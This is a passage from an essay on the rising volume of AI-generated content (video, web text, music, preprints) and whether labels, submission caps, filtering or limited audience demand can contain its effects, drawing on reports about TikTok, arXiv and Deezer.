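The figures for video are less certain. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised text-to-video services will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos in 2026. The team recorded 3.3 million public videos on the feed of OpenAI's Sora over 54 days and followed a public counter on HeyGen's website for 90 days. These two sources imply about 133 million videos a year. Nearly all the rest comes from numbers that six other providers have published, including about 3.8 billion for Grok Imagine. The estimate includes videos that people deleted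 or never posted, so it doesn't show how many anyone watched.

Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* comes closer to measuring what people see. Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, opened a new TikTok account and judged 59% of the videos on the account's main feed to be "AI slop", a common term for low-quality AI content. According to Search Engine Journal, that was 294 of the first 500 videos, and the same test on YouTube Shorts found 104 of 500, or 21%. Kapwing's reviewers judged the videos by eye, and one account with no viewing history can't represent ordinary users. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a June 2025 audit by AI Forensics that found AI content in roughly 25% of top search results for common hashtags.

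### Labels in a growing supply

Most experiments measure what a label does to one item. Suppose a label cuts the effect of each item by 10%, but the number of items doubles. The total effect is then 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times the original. To keep the total constant, the label would have to halve each item's effect. If the number of items triples, the label would have to cut each item's effect by two-thirds. This assumes that people see all the extra items and that each has the same effect as before. Both assumptions are doubtful for a person with an hour a day to scroll, but more realistic for a moderator who has to look at everything.

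More AI content also means more labels. If a person sees 200 items a day and the labelled share rises from 2% to 40%, the number of labels they see rises from 4 to 80. Suppose one labelled item a day is a harmful fake. A viewer who looks closely at every labelled item would check 3 harmless ones a day at the lower share and 79 at the higher share, where they would reasonably stop looking.

There is little direct evidence of this kind of *label fatigue*, because most label experiments last only a few minutes. The basic income experiment linked familiarity with AI to weaker label effects, which is consistent with fatigue, but reading one explanation of AI is quite different from seeing thousands of labels. People do pay less attention to computer security warnings after seeing them many times. A platform could test for the same effect by varying how many AI labels people see over several months.

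The evidence on repetition is better. In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018), Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found that people rated false headlines as more accurate if they had seen them once before, even when the headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. An "AI" label doesn't indicate whether a claim is false, so it is unlikely to work better than that warning. Repetition didn't make completely implausible statements, such as that the Earth is a perfect square, seem more accurate.

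Repeated fakes can also do more damage without becoming more credible, as the Pelosi video did among Americans who saw it twice.

### Rationing papers at arXiv

arXiv managed the growth in submissions by limiting how many papers each person could submit, rather than by relying on labels. The site is the world's largest preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review and volunteer moderators check what arrives. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions therefore roughly doubled over eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about 22 per 100 submissions.

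Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap, says that a person can have only three active submissions at a time and that rejected papers count towards the total. Boboris calls the policy a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

A label wouldn't have saved the moderators much work. Under arXiv's rules, authors may use AI as a tool, so a paper marked "AI-assisted" may be good, and somebody still has to check it.

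In October, submissions rose again to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap, so the rise doesn't prove that it failed. But the cap limits how many papers each person can submit, not the total, so about 21,000 people could submit October's total without anyone exceeding it. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit.

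Avasthi mainly objects that the volunteers' time now limits how much science arXiv can publish, just as AI is letting researchers produce real results faster. The cap does allow each person two papers whatever their quality, so someone with three good ones has to hold one back. Avasthi discloses that the AI model Claude organised the post from a list of grievances and ideas. Readers can't tell from that disclosure whether the argument is right, and arXiv's moderators would have the same problem with a labelled paper.

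Rationing would be harder on social media, where one person can open many accounts. A platform could limit simulated consensus this way only if it knew which accounts belong to the same person, and that would threaten the anonymity of dissidents and whistleblowers.

### Filtering and ranking in bulk

The best argument for marking as a response to volume is that software can read the marks too. Platforms could use them to stop recommending AI files, refuse to pay for views of them or let users hide them, across millions of items at once. Users who hide AI content would also not grow tired of seeing labels. The EU's marking duty applies to each output separately, but it could still help with volume if platforms use the marks.

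Deezer has gone furthest with this approach. Wendel reports that between January 2025 and August 2026 the company removed more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations. It excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments and plans to let users remove AI music from their search results before the end of 2026. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that in July the company also announced it would delete tracks it linked to fraud or that nobody had played for months.

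AI music's share of streams has stayed at 1% to 3% while its share of uploads has nearly tripled. Deezer's exclusion of AI songs from recommendations may have helped keep the streaming share low, but listeners might have ignored the songs anyway. Deezer has published no comparison with users who were still recommended AI songs.

Deezer identifies AI songs with a detector, so it doesn't need generators to mark their output. A filter that relied on marks would give uploaders a strong reason to remove them, and might mostly catch honest musicians who left them in. But a detector can mistake human-made songs for AI ones. With half of about 180,000 daily tracks AI-generated, a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly exclude about 900 human-made tracks a day from recommendations. A wrong "AI" label alone would leave a song available, but a song that Deezer never recommends may not find an audience.

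Other companies' measures are harder to assess:

- YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. It did so under a policy against inauthentic content, and critics said that the crackdown also caught legitimate creators who don't show their faces.
- Pinterest offers filters for AI content, and TikTok announced a tool in 2025 that helps users control how much of it they see. Kapwing's result suggests that a new TikTok user gets a great deal of it by default.
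- NewsGuard sells its list of content farms to advertisers, so that they can avoid paying for space on those sites. It reports that as many as 141 major brands had advertised on such sites in one two-month period, but not how much income the list has cost the farms.

Platforms also have reasons not to filter. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) points out that TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram pay creators for popular content, including slop, while building AI tools that make it easier to produce. YouTube, for example, has added Google's video generator to Shorts.

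Users also want different things. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80% of 9,000 people in eight countries wanted clear labels on AI music, but only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated songs. An optional filter suits this range of opinion better than a ban. However, the filter removes good AI content along with the bad, since a mark shows only how a song was made.

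### How far demand limits the harm

The huge production figures for AI content may matter much less than they seem to if most of that content has no audience. People have limited time, and a song or page that nobody hears or reads can't persuade anyone. Deezer's figures support this view.

People probably see less AI text on the web than a count of pages suggests. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-connected sites. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, but on only 11.6% in the most connected group. The two least connected groups accounted for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021. Over the whole study period, the most connected group held about 4% of pages, but someone who followed links at random would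 have spent about 30% of their time there, though real people don't browse at random.

Demand is a weaker protection when people can't recognise what they are getting. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library, according to Wendel. Yet 74% of streaming users in the survey thought their playlists had none. One track is a small part of a large library, so the 57% figure shows how widely AI music has spread but doesn't show that it has displaced much other music.

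Recommendation systems also determine much of what people see. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found AI-made images or video in 24% of misleading posts on TikTok and 19% on YouTube, but only 2.6% on Instagram. The misleading AI posts in its sample had about 34 million views.

Lack of demand also doesn't protect musicians, because bots create their own audience, or arXiv's moderators, because they have to deal with papers even if no one else ever reads them. Chatbots can also bring obscure sites to people who would never have visited them. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that targeted important races for the US House of Representatives before the November midterms. Google's products avoided promoting them, but ChatGPT used them in its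 answers. A content farm with hardly any readers of its own could reach voters in the same way, and a label on its pages would help those voters only if the chatbot passed it on.
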